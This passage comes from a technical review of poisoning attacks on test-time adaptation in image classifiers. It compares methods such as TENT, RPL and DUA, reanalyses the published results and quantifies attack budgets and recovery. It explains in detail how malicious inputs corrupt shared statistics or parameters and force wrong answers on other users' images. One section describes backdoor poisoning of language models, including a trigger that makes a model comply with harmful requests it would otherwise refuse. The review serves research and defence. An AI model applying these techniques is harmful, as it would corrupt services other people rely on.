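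The formula for $\alpha_k$ makes it possible to work out what share of the statistics comes from poison. The shares that follow are new arithmetic from the published constants, and neither Mirza and colleagues nor Cong and colleagues report them. Each update multiplies everything already in the running average by $1-\alpha_k$. When the first ten inputs to a fresh model are all poisoned, the share left over from training is

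$$\prod_{k=1}^{10}(1-\alpha_k) = 0.901 \times 0.907 \times \dots \times 0.941 \approx 0.45,$$

so the poison supplies about 55%. After 500 benign inputs, the weight has settled at 0.005. Ten poisoned inputs then supply only $1-0.995^{10}$, or about 5%, and 500 of them supply $1-0.995^{500}$, or about 92%.

The table lists these shares with the accuracy that Cong and colleagues measured. The first row is for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on clean images, where its accuracy when frozen was 76.20%. The other rows are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with glass blur, where its accuracy when frozen was 58.10%.

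| Inputs, in order of arrival | Calculated share from poison | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned | 55% | 41.83% |
| 500 benign, then 500 poisoned | 92% | 44.43% |
| 20 poisoned, then 100 benign | 27% | 64.47% |
| 500 poisoned, then 500 benign | 8% | 66.17% |
| 50 poisoned, then 500 benign | 6% | 66.60% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, a fall of 34.37 percentage points after ten inputs. In their introduction, Cong and colleagues attribute this fall to TTT, but their results section refers to the figure for DUA. The baseline confirms that the result is for DUA, and it therefore came from adding random noise. The baseline accuracy of 76.20% is that of the ordinary ResNet-50 they used for DUA, while the two-branch version they used for TTT scored 65.20%.

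It also came from very favourable timing, because the target was newly deployed, which an attacker can't count on under Cong and colleagues' own threat model. After 500 benign inputs, the same ten images would have about a tenth of the influence. An attack would work best just after a service starts or the operator resets the momentum.

Two rows of the table each involve 500 benign and 500 poisoned inputs and differ only in their order. Accuracy was almost 22 points lower when the poisoned inputs came last. An average that favours recent inputs is insensitive to order only if the inputs are broadly alike. Mirza and colleagues concluded that "sample order does not matter" for DUA after results barely varied across 300 runs on shuffled test images, all of them benign.

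The same property limits how long the damage lasts. Once the weight has settled at 0.005, about 138 benign inputs halve the poison's share. When the benign images came last, the ResNet-18 ended up more accurate than its frozen version. The share is only a rough guide to the damage, because some of what a noisy image adds to the statistics comes from the underlying picture and is useful.

### Rewarding confidence

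TENT does use gradients, but it needs no side task. For each batch of $B$ inputs, the service computes a new mean and variance, makes its predictions, and then adjusts the affine parameters to lower the average prediction entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \gamma}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta - \eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \beta},$$

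where $p_{ic}$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$ for input $i$. TENT replaces the mean and variance with every batch, so only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can carry a poison into later ones.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) chose this objective in *Tent* because confident predictions tend to be correct. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the model's low-entropy predictions had lower error rates. This tendency can fail even without an attacker. When they used Tent to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

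They also noticed that a model could satisfy the objective for a single prediction by giving all the probability to the class it already ranked highest. They guard against this by adjusting parameters shared by every prediction in the batch. This makes it harder for the model to reach a trivial answer for one image, but it also lets an attacker's image influence the parameters used for everyone else's.

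Cong and colleagues' poison raises the entropy of the target's prediction. TENT then updates the target to be more confident about the poisoned image, without any information about which class is correct. The update favours whichever class is slightly ahead, so it changes the model's shared parameters to reinforce a nearly arbitrary guess.

Su and colleagues' high-entropy attack, which spreads the probability across only the wrong classes, should push the updates in a more consistent direction. When the correct class has much less probability than the others, lowering the entropy reduces that class's probability further. This may partly explain why the attack worked so well against TENT. The attack requires the attacker to know the correct labels for their own images.

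### Training on the model's own guesses

RPL (robust pseudo-labelling) adjusts the same parameters as TENT with a different loss. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, take the class the model currently favours as the pseudo-label and minimise

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability of that class and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. At $q = 1$ it is simply $1-p$.

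Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) introduced the formula in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, for training on datasets that contain human annotators' mistakes. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{\,q}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label, so examples with low-probability labels have less effect. With $q = 0.8$, the value Cong and colleagues used, the multiplier is 0.92 for a label with 90% probability and 0.28 for one with 20%.

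Against RPL, Cong and colleagues reuse the images they made for TENT. Raising the entropy lowers the probability of the most likely class, which raises the RPL loss. The update again moves the model towards an arbitrary guess, but usually by less. After 40 poisoned batches, accuracy under fog fell by 12.53 percentage points with TENT and by 7.73 with RPL. TENT also improved more than RPL on benign inputs.

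A calculation from the two formulas helps explain both results. Suppose there are ten classes, the leading class has probability $p$, and the other nine share the remaining probability equally. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes up the leading class's score (the number the network converts into a probability), before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Probability of leading class | Push from TENT | Push from RPL ($q=0.8$) |
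|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Both methods barely change the model when it is already sure about an input, as it is for many benign images. TENT's strongest push is more than twice as large as RPL's, so with equal learning rates TENT would tend to gain more from good inputs and lose more from bad ones. Cong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that RPL's losses covered a narrower range. In the ten-class example, RPL's loss can't exceed 1.05, while TENT's entropy loss can reach 2.30.

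As the top row shows, TENT would not respond at all if the model were perfectly unsure, because no class would be ahead. The strongest push comes from images that leave the model moderately unsure, so maximum entropy is not quite the right target for an attack on TENT. Cong and colleagues' images may work partly because they transfer imperfectly, so an image with nearly maximal entropy on the surrogate has somewhat less on the target.

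The "robust" in RPL's name does not imply that it resists attack. Zhang and Sabuncu's theoretical guarantees assume that labelling mistakes within a class are random and do not depend on the image. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing images that the model will mislabel. Even without an attacker, a model's mistakes are concentrated on images that are hard for it to classify.

The model also has no independent teacher to supply its pseudo-labels. Rusak and colleagues compared three schedules for updating the teacher. On corrupted ImageNet images, the normalised error score was 54.0 with a fixed teacher, 49.7 with updates once per epoch, and 49.2 with updates after every step. Updating after every step gave the lowest error, but it is also the most exposed to poisoning because a poisoned update immediately changes the labels for the next batch.

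For this kind of learning, taking only one pass may protect the model. Rusak and colleagues found that entropy minimisation and RPL both collapse after some number of epochs, even without an attacker. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) also warns that errors can accumulate under entropy minimisation. These methods rely on a link between confidence and correctness, which adaptation can weaken. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, the average gap between a ResNet-50's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.3% to 10.6% with either method. Extra passes would give a test-time poison more chances to act, but they could also ruin the model without any poison.

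### When labels arrive one at a time

Researchers had studied attacks on single-pass learning before test-time adaptation became popular. In online learning, a model makes a prediction for each input, receives the correct label, and updates before moving to the next one. A spam filter that learns from users' reports works roughly like this. Online learning passes over a stream once, as test-time adaptation does, but it uses labels, as conventional training does.

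Sun and colleagues note that theorists of online learning usually assume an adversary chooses each label. They measure regret, which is how much worse the model does than the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. This framework doesn't apply to TTT because the labels are never revealed.

The toy network from earlier shows how much a label is worth to an attacker. If the attacker can submit an input $x$ with a label $y$ for the main task, one step changes the prediction for another user's input $u$ by

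$$\eta\,(y - v^\top A x)\,(v^\top v)\,(x^\top u).$$

The attacker can choose $y$ to make the error $y - v^\top A x$ positive or negative, and as large as the system allows, even with an ordinary picture. In test-time adaptation, the attacker has to create the error by altering the picture, either by searching for a suitable alteration on a surrogate model or by settling for random noise.

Cong and colleagues call poisoning attacks on online learning the closest earlier work to their own. They say those attacks assume white-box access and partial knowledge of the test data, while their own attacker has neither. Going by that description, test-time poisoning takes away the labels but can also work with much less access, as Cong and colleagues show, so it isn't simply a harder version of an established attack.

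### Poisoning a language model in one pass

Image classifiers typically train for many epochs, as in Cong and colleagues' comparison. Developers usually pretrain large language models in roughly one pass because they have so much text. If training-time poisoning required repeated exposure, these models should be hard to poison.

The 250-document result mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with planted documents scattered at random through the data. Each planted document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity (how unpredictable the model's output is). A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text. The attack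 failed with 100 planted documents, but models trained with 250 or 500 finished with rises of more than 200.

The earlier *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) looked for the smallest share of the training data an attacker would need to control. Souly and colleagues directly tested whether this share or the number of poisoned examples mattered more. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter language model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even as the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%.

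Their fine-tuning experiments test the single-pass question more directly, because they ran for exactly one epoch. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The attacker plants many versions of a document, all linking the trigger to the same bad behaviour, so the model is trained on that association repeatedly even if no document appears twice in such a run. A test-time attacker can similarly send many different poisoned images.

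How the poisoned examples are distributed across batches may matter too. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but leave this for further study. If the same holds for test-time adaptation, filling one TENT batch with poisoned images would do less than spreading the same images over several batches, because TENT takes one step per batch regardless of how many poisoned images the batch contains.

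Later training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate declined at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and draw no conclusion about the cause. DUA's recovery is easier to explain, because every benign image overwrites part of the same running averages. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so clean training may do little to undo what the model learned about it.

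These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a single pass protects a model. They don't show that the missing labels are unimportant, because a language model in pretraining learns to predict the next token, and Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote those tokens, choosing both the trigger and the response to it. Under TENT or RPL, an attacker can submit the trigger but can't specify the response. Cong and colleagues avoid this problem by aiming only to lower accuracy, which doesn't require the model to learn any particular wrong answer. Wu and colleagues, and Nguyen and Nguyen, got adapting models to give chosen wrong answers, but their attackers used the target's current parameters or its initial public ones.

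## Benign and malicious inputs in the same batch and stream

The third item on Cong and colleagues' list is that malicious inputs share a service with everyone else's. They consider this a disadvantage for the attacker, because ordinary inputs keep changing the model the attacker is trying to corrupt. But sharing a service also lets one person's input affect another person's answer.

A malicious input can affect predictions on benign inputs in two ways. If the service processes both inputs in one batch and computes shared statistics, the effect is immediate and requires no learning. If the service keeps the parameter changes that the malicious input causes, the effect reaches users who arrive later. TENT allows both kinds of harm. TeBN allows only the first, because it recomputes normalisation statistics for each batch and keeps nothing afterwards. In Cong and colleagues' experiments, TTT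 allows only the second, because it takes one image at a time and their TTT models compute a separate mean and variance for each image.

Wu and colleagues excluded single-image methods from their study because these methods predict each input independently. A malicious input therefore can't harm others in the same batch, but it can still harm predictions for the next user if the method keeps its updates between inputs.

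### How far one input can move a shared average

Suppose a batch contains $N$ inputs, of which $k$ are malicious. At one point in the network, let the benign inputs have mean $\mu_{ben}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{ben}$, and the malicious ones $\mu_{mal}$ and $\sigma^2_{mal}$. The mean of the whole batch is

$$\mu = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\mu_{ben} + \frac{k}{N}\,\mu_{mal}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu - \mu_{ben} = \frac{k}{N}\,(\mu_{mal}-\mu_{ben}).$$

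With 10 malicious inputs in a batch of 200, $k/N$ is 0.05, so the malicious inputs must lie twenty times as far from the benign mean as the shift they cause. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation to prove that a single malicious input can move a mean as far as the attacker likes, and proposes using the median instead.

The layer also divides by the standard deviation, however, and malicious inputs that lie far away increase it:

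$$\sigma^2 = \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\sigma^2_{ben} + \frac{k}{N}\,\sigma^2_{mal} + \frac{k}{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)(\mu_{mal}-\mu_{ben})^2.$$

The table shows this calculation for 10 malicious inputs in 200, assuming each group has a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the average benign input would have a normalized value of 0, and two benign inputs one standard deviation apart would still be 1 apart after normalization.

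| Distance between the two means | Shift in batch mean | Batch standard deviation | Normalized value of the average benign input | Remaining gap between the two benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.09 | −0.09 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.48 | −0.17 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.40 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 4.47 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

Malicious inputs can move the mean without limit, but normalization bounds how far they can shift the benign inputs. If k of the N inputs in a batch are malicious, the average normalized benign value never falls below $-\sqrt{(k/N)/(1-k/N)}$, which is −0.23 for a 5% malicious share and −0.5 for a 20% share. Very extreme malicious inputs mainly squeeze the benign values together until the later layers can barely distinguish them.

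The effect also depends on where the victim's value lies. If $\hat z_t$ is the normalized value of the victim's input and $\hat z_i$ that of one malicious input, a small increase in the malicious input's raw value $z_i$ changes $\hat z_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \hat z_t}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{1+\hat z_t\,\hat z_i}{N\sigma}.$$

Wu and colleagues also derive this relation, but their printed version mistakenly has a minus sign instead of a plus. The error probably didn't affect their experiments, because the attack computes its gradients through the whole network. One input's influence is inversely proportional to $N$. It is strongest when the victim's and attacker's values are both far from the mean on the same side, because the changes in mean and variance then act in the same direction.

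A change of 0.2 in one normalized value would rarely alter a prediction. But a network such as ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalization layers, each with many channels, and an attacker can choose pixels that disturb all of them in a direction that helps the attack. Each layer also receives values that earlier layers have distorted. When Wu and colleagues compared the statistics with and without an attack, the difference was small in most layers and much larger in the last few.

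The batch mean depends on the share of malicious inputs, not on batch size. Park and colleagues kept that share at about 20% and attacked TeBN on CIFAR10-C with batches of different sizes. Consistent with this, the attack forced a chosen wrong answer 83.91% of the time in batches of 200 and 84.60% of the time in batches of 16. They remark that smaller batches make the attack harder because there is less malicious data, but their figures for ordinary normalisation show no such trend.

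Adding more benign inputs to a batch weakens this test-time attack, but adding clean text to a training set did little to weaken Souly and colleagues' training-time backdoors.

### Forcing a chosen answer on another user's image

Wu and colleagues built their attack, which they call the Distribution Invading Attack, on these shared statistics. In the targeted version, the attacker picks one benign image in the batch, $x_{tgt}$, and a wrong label for it, $y_{tgt}$. The attacker then solves

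$$\min_{X_{mal}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{tgt};\, \theta^*),\, y_{tgt}\big), \qquad \theta^* = \theta_A^* \cup \{\mu(X), \sigma^2(X)\} \cup \theta_F,$$

$$\theta_A^* = \arg\min_{\theta_A} \; \mathcal{L}_{TTA}(X;\, \theta_A), \qquad X = X_{mal} \cup X_{ben}.$$

The adapted model $\theta^*$ has three parts. The method trains $\theta_A$, usually the affine parameters, by minimising its loss $\mathcal{L}_{TTA}$ on the batch $X$. It computes the means and variances from $X$ and keeps the remaining weights $\theta_F$ fixed.

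Wu and colleagues reduce this two-level problem to one level by assuming that $\theta_A$ stays fixed. This is nearly true, because most methods take only one short step per batch. The malicious images then affect the victim only through the mean and variance, and the attacker can adjust their pixels directly, in 500 small steps. Under the same assumption, the poison in a conventional training-time attack would have no effect, because it acts only through the trained parameters.

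The simpler attack doesn't require the attacker to know which adaptation method the service uses. It was also about as effective as solving the full two-level problem, which took roughly ten times as long and changed the success rate by at most 2.54 percentage points in any reported comparison.

Wu and colleagues tested TeBN, TENT, RPL and three other ways of learning from pseudo-labels. Each trial used one batch of 200 images, with a victim and a wrong label chosen at random. They ran 750 trials for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C, with corruptions of medium severity. The malicious images could have any valid pixel values, so they did not need to look natural. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six methods.

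| Benchmark | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 23.20% | 25.87% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 45.73% | 55.47% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 82.93% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 26.13% | 46.80% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 71.60% | 93.73% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 99.87% | 100.00% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 57.87% | 80.80% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 92.80% | 99.47% |
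| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Ten malicious images controlled the victim's label in at least 92.80% of trials on ImageNet-C, but in only about a quarter of trials on CIFAR-10-C. The choice of network can't fully explain this difference, because the attack also worked much better on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10-C, even though both used the same type of network and images of the same size.

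A more likely explanation is that predictions are easier to change when the model is less confident in them. Wu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as the corruption became more severe, which they attribute to lower confidence. Success also varied with the type of corruption, and with five malicious images and TeBN on ImageNet-C, it ranged from 48% for changed brightness, which barely affects the model, to 100% for defocus blur. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, but the pattern is a problem for services that use adaptation, because they need it most when the model is least confident.

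An average over random victims also hides how much victims differ. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, make this objection to research on training-time poisoning and argue that evaluations should concentrate on the examples that are hardest to poison. The objection also applies to test-time poisoning, where a success rate of 25% could mean that every image is at moderate risk, or that a quarter are very easy to attack and the rest are nearly safe.

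The untargeted version raises the error on all benign images in the batch. With TENT and 40 malicious images, the error rose from 10.47% to 27.01% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33.31% to 54.44% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 45.45% to 75.01%. The other five methods did not do much better, and the smallest increase on ImageNet-C was 23.80 points. Rifat and colleagues later showed that the untargeted version depends heavily on the attacker knowing the correct labels of other users' images.

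Forcing one wrong answer can also cause errors on other images in the batch, which might give the attack away. Wu and colleagues therefore tried adding a second term to the objective,

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{tgt};\theta^*),\, y_{tgt}\big) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(X_{rest};\theta^*),\, Y_{rest}\big),$$

where $X_{rest}$ is the other benign images, $Y_{rest}$ their correct labels, and $\omega$ a weight. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and TeBN, a weight of 0.1 limited the loss of accuracy on the other images to about 2%, and the attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Nguyen and Nguyen class this attack among those that target whole classes and are easy to notice, but that description doesn't fit a version that targets a single image and protects the rest.

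These results weaken the case for treating shared traffic as an obstacle. The attack works only because malicious and benign inputs share a batch.

### Damage that ends with the batch

Su and colleagues object that such results may overstate the risk to adaptation itself. An attacker who can see the benign images in a batch may tailor the malicious ones to those particular images by distorting the normalisation that the whole batch shares. According to Su and colleagues, these malicious inputs have little effect once the service puts them in a separate batch.

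The design of Wu and colleagues' attack supports this objection. The one-level version ignores any change in the weights, so it is not designed to harm later users. They also measured success only within the poisoned batch. TeBN keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so any damage to it could not have lasted.

Their results suggest that updating the weights hinders the attack. On ImageNet-C, attacks with five malicious images succeeded against TENT in 75.73% of trials at the usual learning rate but in only 52.00% at five times that rate. The attacker assumes the weights will stay fixed, and larger updates make that assumption less accurate. With 20 malicious images, though, the attack succeeded every time at either rate.

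Park and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much of the damage persists. In their "instant" attack, the model adapts to benign batches and then receives one that contains malicious images, while in their "cumulative" attack every batch contains them. With 40 malicious images per batch of 200 on CIFAR10-C, TENT's error under the untargeted attack was 28.13% in the instant case and 35.70% in the cumulative case.

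Accumulated damage may explain only part of TENT's 7.57-point rise in error. TeBN's error also rose, from 31.02% to 35.30%, even though TeBN cannot accumulate damage, so some other difference between the two set-ups must explain its increase. If that difference affected TENT equally, lasting damage to the weights would account for only about three of the 7.57 points. The success rate of targeted attacks on TENT hardly changed, from 72.36% to 74.18%.

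Su and colleagues also adapted the attack to their stricter conditions. Their attacker uses the initial model instead of the current one, splits a set of images in half, and alters one half to cause errors on the other, which stands in for other users' images. The poisoned batches are then interleaved with benign ones. With half the stream malicious, the error on CIFAR10-C rose only from 19.72% to 26.04% for TENT and from 18.03% to 18.94% for EATA. TENT's error rose more on CIFAR100-C, from 60.25% to 74.79%.

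This comparison can't isolate the effect of using separate batches, because the attacker also lost access to the current parameters and to other users' images, and could change each pixel by only a limited amount.

Su and colleagues are right that Wu and colleagues' success rates are little evidence of lasting damage to the model, but a user whose image shares a batch with malicious ones still receives a wrong answer. The practical danger depends more on how a service forms its batches. An outsider can't use this attack if the service never mixes inputs from different customers. Even if it does, the attacker has to get into the victim's batch and, in the published version, read the other images in it. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar images from the internet might work when the attacker can't see those in the batch, but leave this to later work.

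### Poison spread through a stream

Cong and colleagues measure only lasting damage. After feeding a model a stream of inputs, they score it on 1,000 separate benign images. For TTT and TENT, they let the model adapt to those images before it predicts, then undo that adaptation. No malicious image shares a batch with the images they score, so any drop in their score must come from parameters that earlier inputs changed.

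In the first test, each incoming sample has a fixed probability of being poisoned. TTT received 100 images and TENT received 40 batches, and both used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. TTT's accuracy on clean photographs was 93.43% with no poison, 88.50% when the probability was 50%, and 86.60% when it was 80%. For TENT, a probability of 20% lowered accuracy by 2.90 percentage points on clean photographs, 4.90 on images with fog, 6.60 on images with glass blur and 11.60 on images with changed contrast.

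They also report that a 10% poisoning ratio lowered TTT's performance by 6.13 points, but they don't say on which images. The images were presumably corrupted, because even a 50% ratio lowered performance by less than 5 points on clean photographs.

Benign traffic protected the model fairly well against the attacks behind these figures, but Su and colleagues' stronger attacks did much more damage at the same ratios. The table gives the error on benign CIFAR10-C images for each method under the attack that worked best against it. This was the high-entropy attack for TENT and the balanced low-entropy attack for EATA, both with feature regularisation.

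| Poisoned share of the stream | TENT, no attack | TENT, attacked | EATA, no attack | EATA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.72% | 39.20% | 17.99% | 22.20% |
| 20% | 20.39% | 62.19% | 17.76% | 28.29% |
| 50% | 19.72% | 73.86% | 18.03% | 45.20% |

TENT's error nearly doubled even when nine of every ten inputs were benign. Diluting the poisoned inputs helped EATA more, and the extra error from the attack was roughly proportional to the share of poisoned inputs.

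Several differences between the experiments could explain why the attack harmed TENT so much more in Su and colleagues' test than in Cong and colleagues' test. Su and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range, compared with about 12.5% in the other test. Their attacker also kept a surrogate model up to date, and their target model adapted to one type of corruption after another without a reset, which gave the damage more time to build up.

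Su and colleagues also compared poison spread evenly through the stream with the same amount concentrated in a short period. They say concentrated poison generally does more harm, probably because consecutive poisoned updates mislead the model more. For their own two attacks, the difference was small. Averaged over seven adaptation methods on CIFAR10-C, concentrating the poison raised the error from 35.61% to 36.42% for the low-entropy attack and from 36.25% to 36.78% for the high-entropy one.

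Timing mattered more for some other attacks. Concentrating Cong and colleagues' poison raised TENT's error from 33.78% to 40.31%, but doing the same with the adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack lowered it from 26.04% to 22.84%. An attacker who can't control when inputs arrive therefore doesn't always lose much. DUA is an exception, since its running averages give more weight to recent inputs.

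### How much benign traffic repairs

A model that has already adapted to many benign inputs might be harder to poison. Cong and colleagues tested this by sending benign images with glass blur to TTT before the poisoned ones. With no benign images first, 200 poisoned images lowered accuracy by 37.70 points, compared with 32.80 points after 5,000 benign images. The benign images had a larger effect when the attack used only 100 poisoned images, reducing the accuracy loss from 36.90 points to 22.60.

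The 5,000 benign images gave weak protection for their number. They had raised accuracy by only 8.50 points, and 100 poisoned images lowered it by more than twice as much. This is consistent with the benign images' near-zero rotation losses, which mean that they barely change the model.

Benign inputs that arrive after the poison appear to help more. Cong and colleagues report that accuracy returned to normal for all four methods they attacked, and they call recovery from their attack "inevitable". They give exact numbers only for DUA, which recovered after 500 benign inputs.

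Benign inputs could plausibly help a TTT model recover from poisoning. Once poison has damaged the shared layers, the model should start to misjudge how far benign images have been rotated. Their losses then rise, which makes their updates larger. Because the service has the correct angles, these updates push the model back towards a useful state.

TENT has no such correct answer to return to, and a damaged model can misclassify benign images with high confidence. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C without any attack, TENT ended with an error of 60.25%, compared with 46.23% for the frozen model, so benign traffic alone had made the model worse.

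Some of the poisons even lowered TENT's error. One type, made by maximising the model's error on each image, brought it down to 42.36%. The model tends to make confident predictions on such images, and TENT adapts very little to those, so the poisons may only have slowed adaptation that was already harmful. TENT therefore seems far from certain to recover on a long and varied stream.

The benign inputs also need to resemble the inputs the model will receive next. In their repair tests, Cong and colleagues adapted and scored models on the same type of corruption. When they adapted a model to one type and scored it on another, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. A service whose users send very different kinds of images therefore can't count on one group's traffic to undo damage that affects another group.

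Even when a model recovers, its wrong answers in the meantime have already harmed the users who received them. Cong and colleagues make this point about safety-critical uses, where a temporary loss of accuracy could cause an accident. They leave it to future work to study how an attacker might cause permanent damage.

Once a model is released with its parameters frozen, benign queries can't weaken poison introduced during training. The poison stays at full strength until the developer retrains or edits the model, and further training on clean data may weaken it without removing it, as Souly and colleagues found with their backdoors. The developer also has to notice the problem first, which is difficult when the attack affects only a few chosen inputs. Xu and colleagues point out that targeted poisoning doesn't show in a model's overall behaviour, and they recommend that defenders look in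 advance for the individual examples that are easiest to attack.

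## How many inputs an attack needs, and what gives it away

Someone who poisons a training set can finish before the model is deployed, but a test-time attacker has to send every poisoned input to a running service, whose operator can count inputs, inspect them and block the sender. Cong and colleagues therefore list the query budget as a disadvantage of test-time attacks.

### What counts towards the budget

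Cong and colleagues define the budget as the number of poisoned inputs, all of which their attacker prepares in advance without sending anything to the target. Other attackers also send probing queries to find out how the model responds. Su and colleagues argue that every input from the attacker should count toward the budget, poisoned or clean, because repeated queries from one user could easily trigger an alert. However, their experiments did not include an alert system, and an attacker with several accounts would be harder to spot.

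A raw count doesn't show how much of the traffic the attacker has to supply. A thousand images would swamp a quiet service and disappear in a busy one. Su and colleagues therefore fix the attacker's share of the stream,

$$r = \frac{|B_a|}{|B_a| + |B_b|},$$

where $|B_a|$ is the number of inputs from the attacker and $|B_b|$ the number from everyone else. They set $r$ to 50% unless they are studying the effect of the share itself.

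Larger alterations can do more damage per image but are easier to notice. Su and colleagues want the poison to be hard to notice, but they allow changes of up to 30% of a pixel's brightness range, which would often be visible. Nguyen and Nguyen allow only about 6%, and their attack became less successful against every adaptation method when they halved this limit and then halved it again.

### Why repeated probing works badly

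An attacker who can't compute a model's gradient can estimate it from the model's answers. The simplest method is to submit two copies of an image $x$, one with a single pixel value raised by a small amount $h$ and one with the same value lowered by $h$. If $e_j$ picks out that pixel value and $\ell$ is the loss the attacker wants to change, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\ell(x + h e_j;\, \theta) - \ell(x - h e_j;\, \theta)}{2h}.$$

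A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. Better methods take far fewer queries, but they still rely on comparing answers from a model that stays the same.

Su and colleagues object that an adapting model changes with every query. A short calculation shows how much harm this does to the estimate. If the first copy reaches the model with parameters $\theta_t$ and the second reaches it with $\theta_{t+1}$, the attacker gets approximately

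$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\ell(x;\, \theta_t) - \ell(x;\, \theta_{t+1})}{2h}.$$

The extra term comes from the change in the model between the two queries, not from the pixel, and dividing by the small number $2h$ magnifies it. With $h = 0.01$, a change of only 0.002 in the loss adds an error of 0.1 to the slope. A larger $h$ would shrink this error but give a cruder estimate. Other users' inputs also change the model between the two queries, and if the service recomputes normalisation statistics for each batch, its answer depends on which images share the batch.

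Episodic adaptation would remove most of this difficulty because the service would reset to the same parameters before each query, but the reset would also discard any poison.

Su and colleagues' attacker avoids the problem by adjusting each image over 40 rounds on the surrogate, then submitting it to the service once. The attack raised TENT's error on CIFAR10-C to 66.95% with 10 rounds and 74.36% with 20, and further rounds made no real difference. EATA needed more rounds, with its error reaching 39.70% after 20, 45.20% after 40 and 45.99% after 50. Su and colleagues call these rounds "queries", but the service never receives them, so they take computing time without creating any risk of detection. Changes in the target model therefore do little to hinder an attacker with a good surrogate.

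A changing model is less of a problem for Hoang and colleagues' attacker, who only needs to know which images the model currently gets wrong. Every submission can both probe and poison the model. But the attacker resubmits images, and a simple check for duplicates might reveal them.

### Published budgets compared

The table lists the main attacks in common units. "Updates" is the number of times the model adapted to batches or single inputs that contained poison. The last column gives accuracy, error or success, whichever the original experiment reported, so some effect sizes can't be compared directly.

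| Attack and target | Malicious inputs | Updates | Share of traffic during attack | Largest change to a pixel | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues, TTT | 50 | 50 | 100% | 12.5% of full range | Accuracy under glass blur 30.87%, against 61.90% when frozen |
| Cong and colleagues, TTT | 100 | 100 | 100% | 12.5% | Accuracy under glass blur 26.97%, against 61.90% when frozen |
| Cong and colleagues, TENT | 8,000 | 40 | 100% | 12.5% | Accuracy down 12.53 points under fog and 15.20 under changed contrast |
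| Cong and colleagues, RPL | 8,000 | 40 | 100% | 12.5% | Accuracy down 7.73 points under fog and 10.07 under changed contrast |
| Cong and colleagues, DUA | 10 | 10 | 100% | Random noise | Accuracy on clean images down from 76.20% to 41.83% |
| Wu and colleagues, six methods | 10 | 1 | 5% | No limit | Chosen label on one CIFAR-10-C image in about a quarter of trials |
| Su and colleagues, TENT | Set by share | Many | 10% | 30% | Error up from 20.72% to 39.20% |
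| Su and colleagues, TENT | Set by share | Many | 50% | 30% | Error up from 19.72% to 73.86% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen, five methods | 100 per batch | 1 per batch | 50% | 6.3% | Chosen label on about 90% of marked images |
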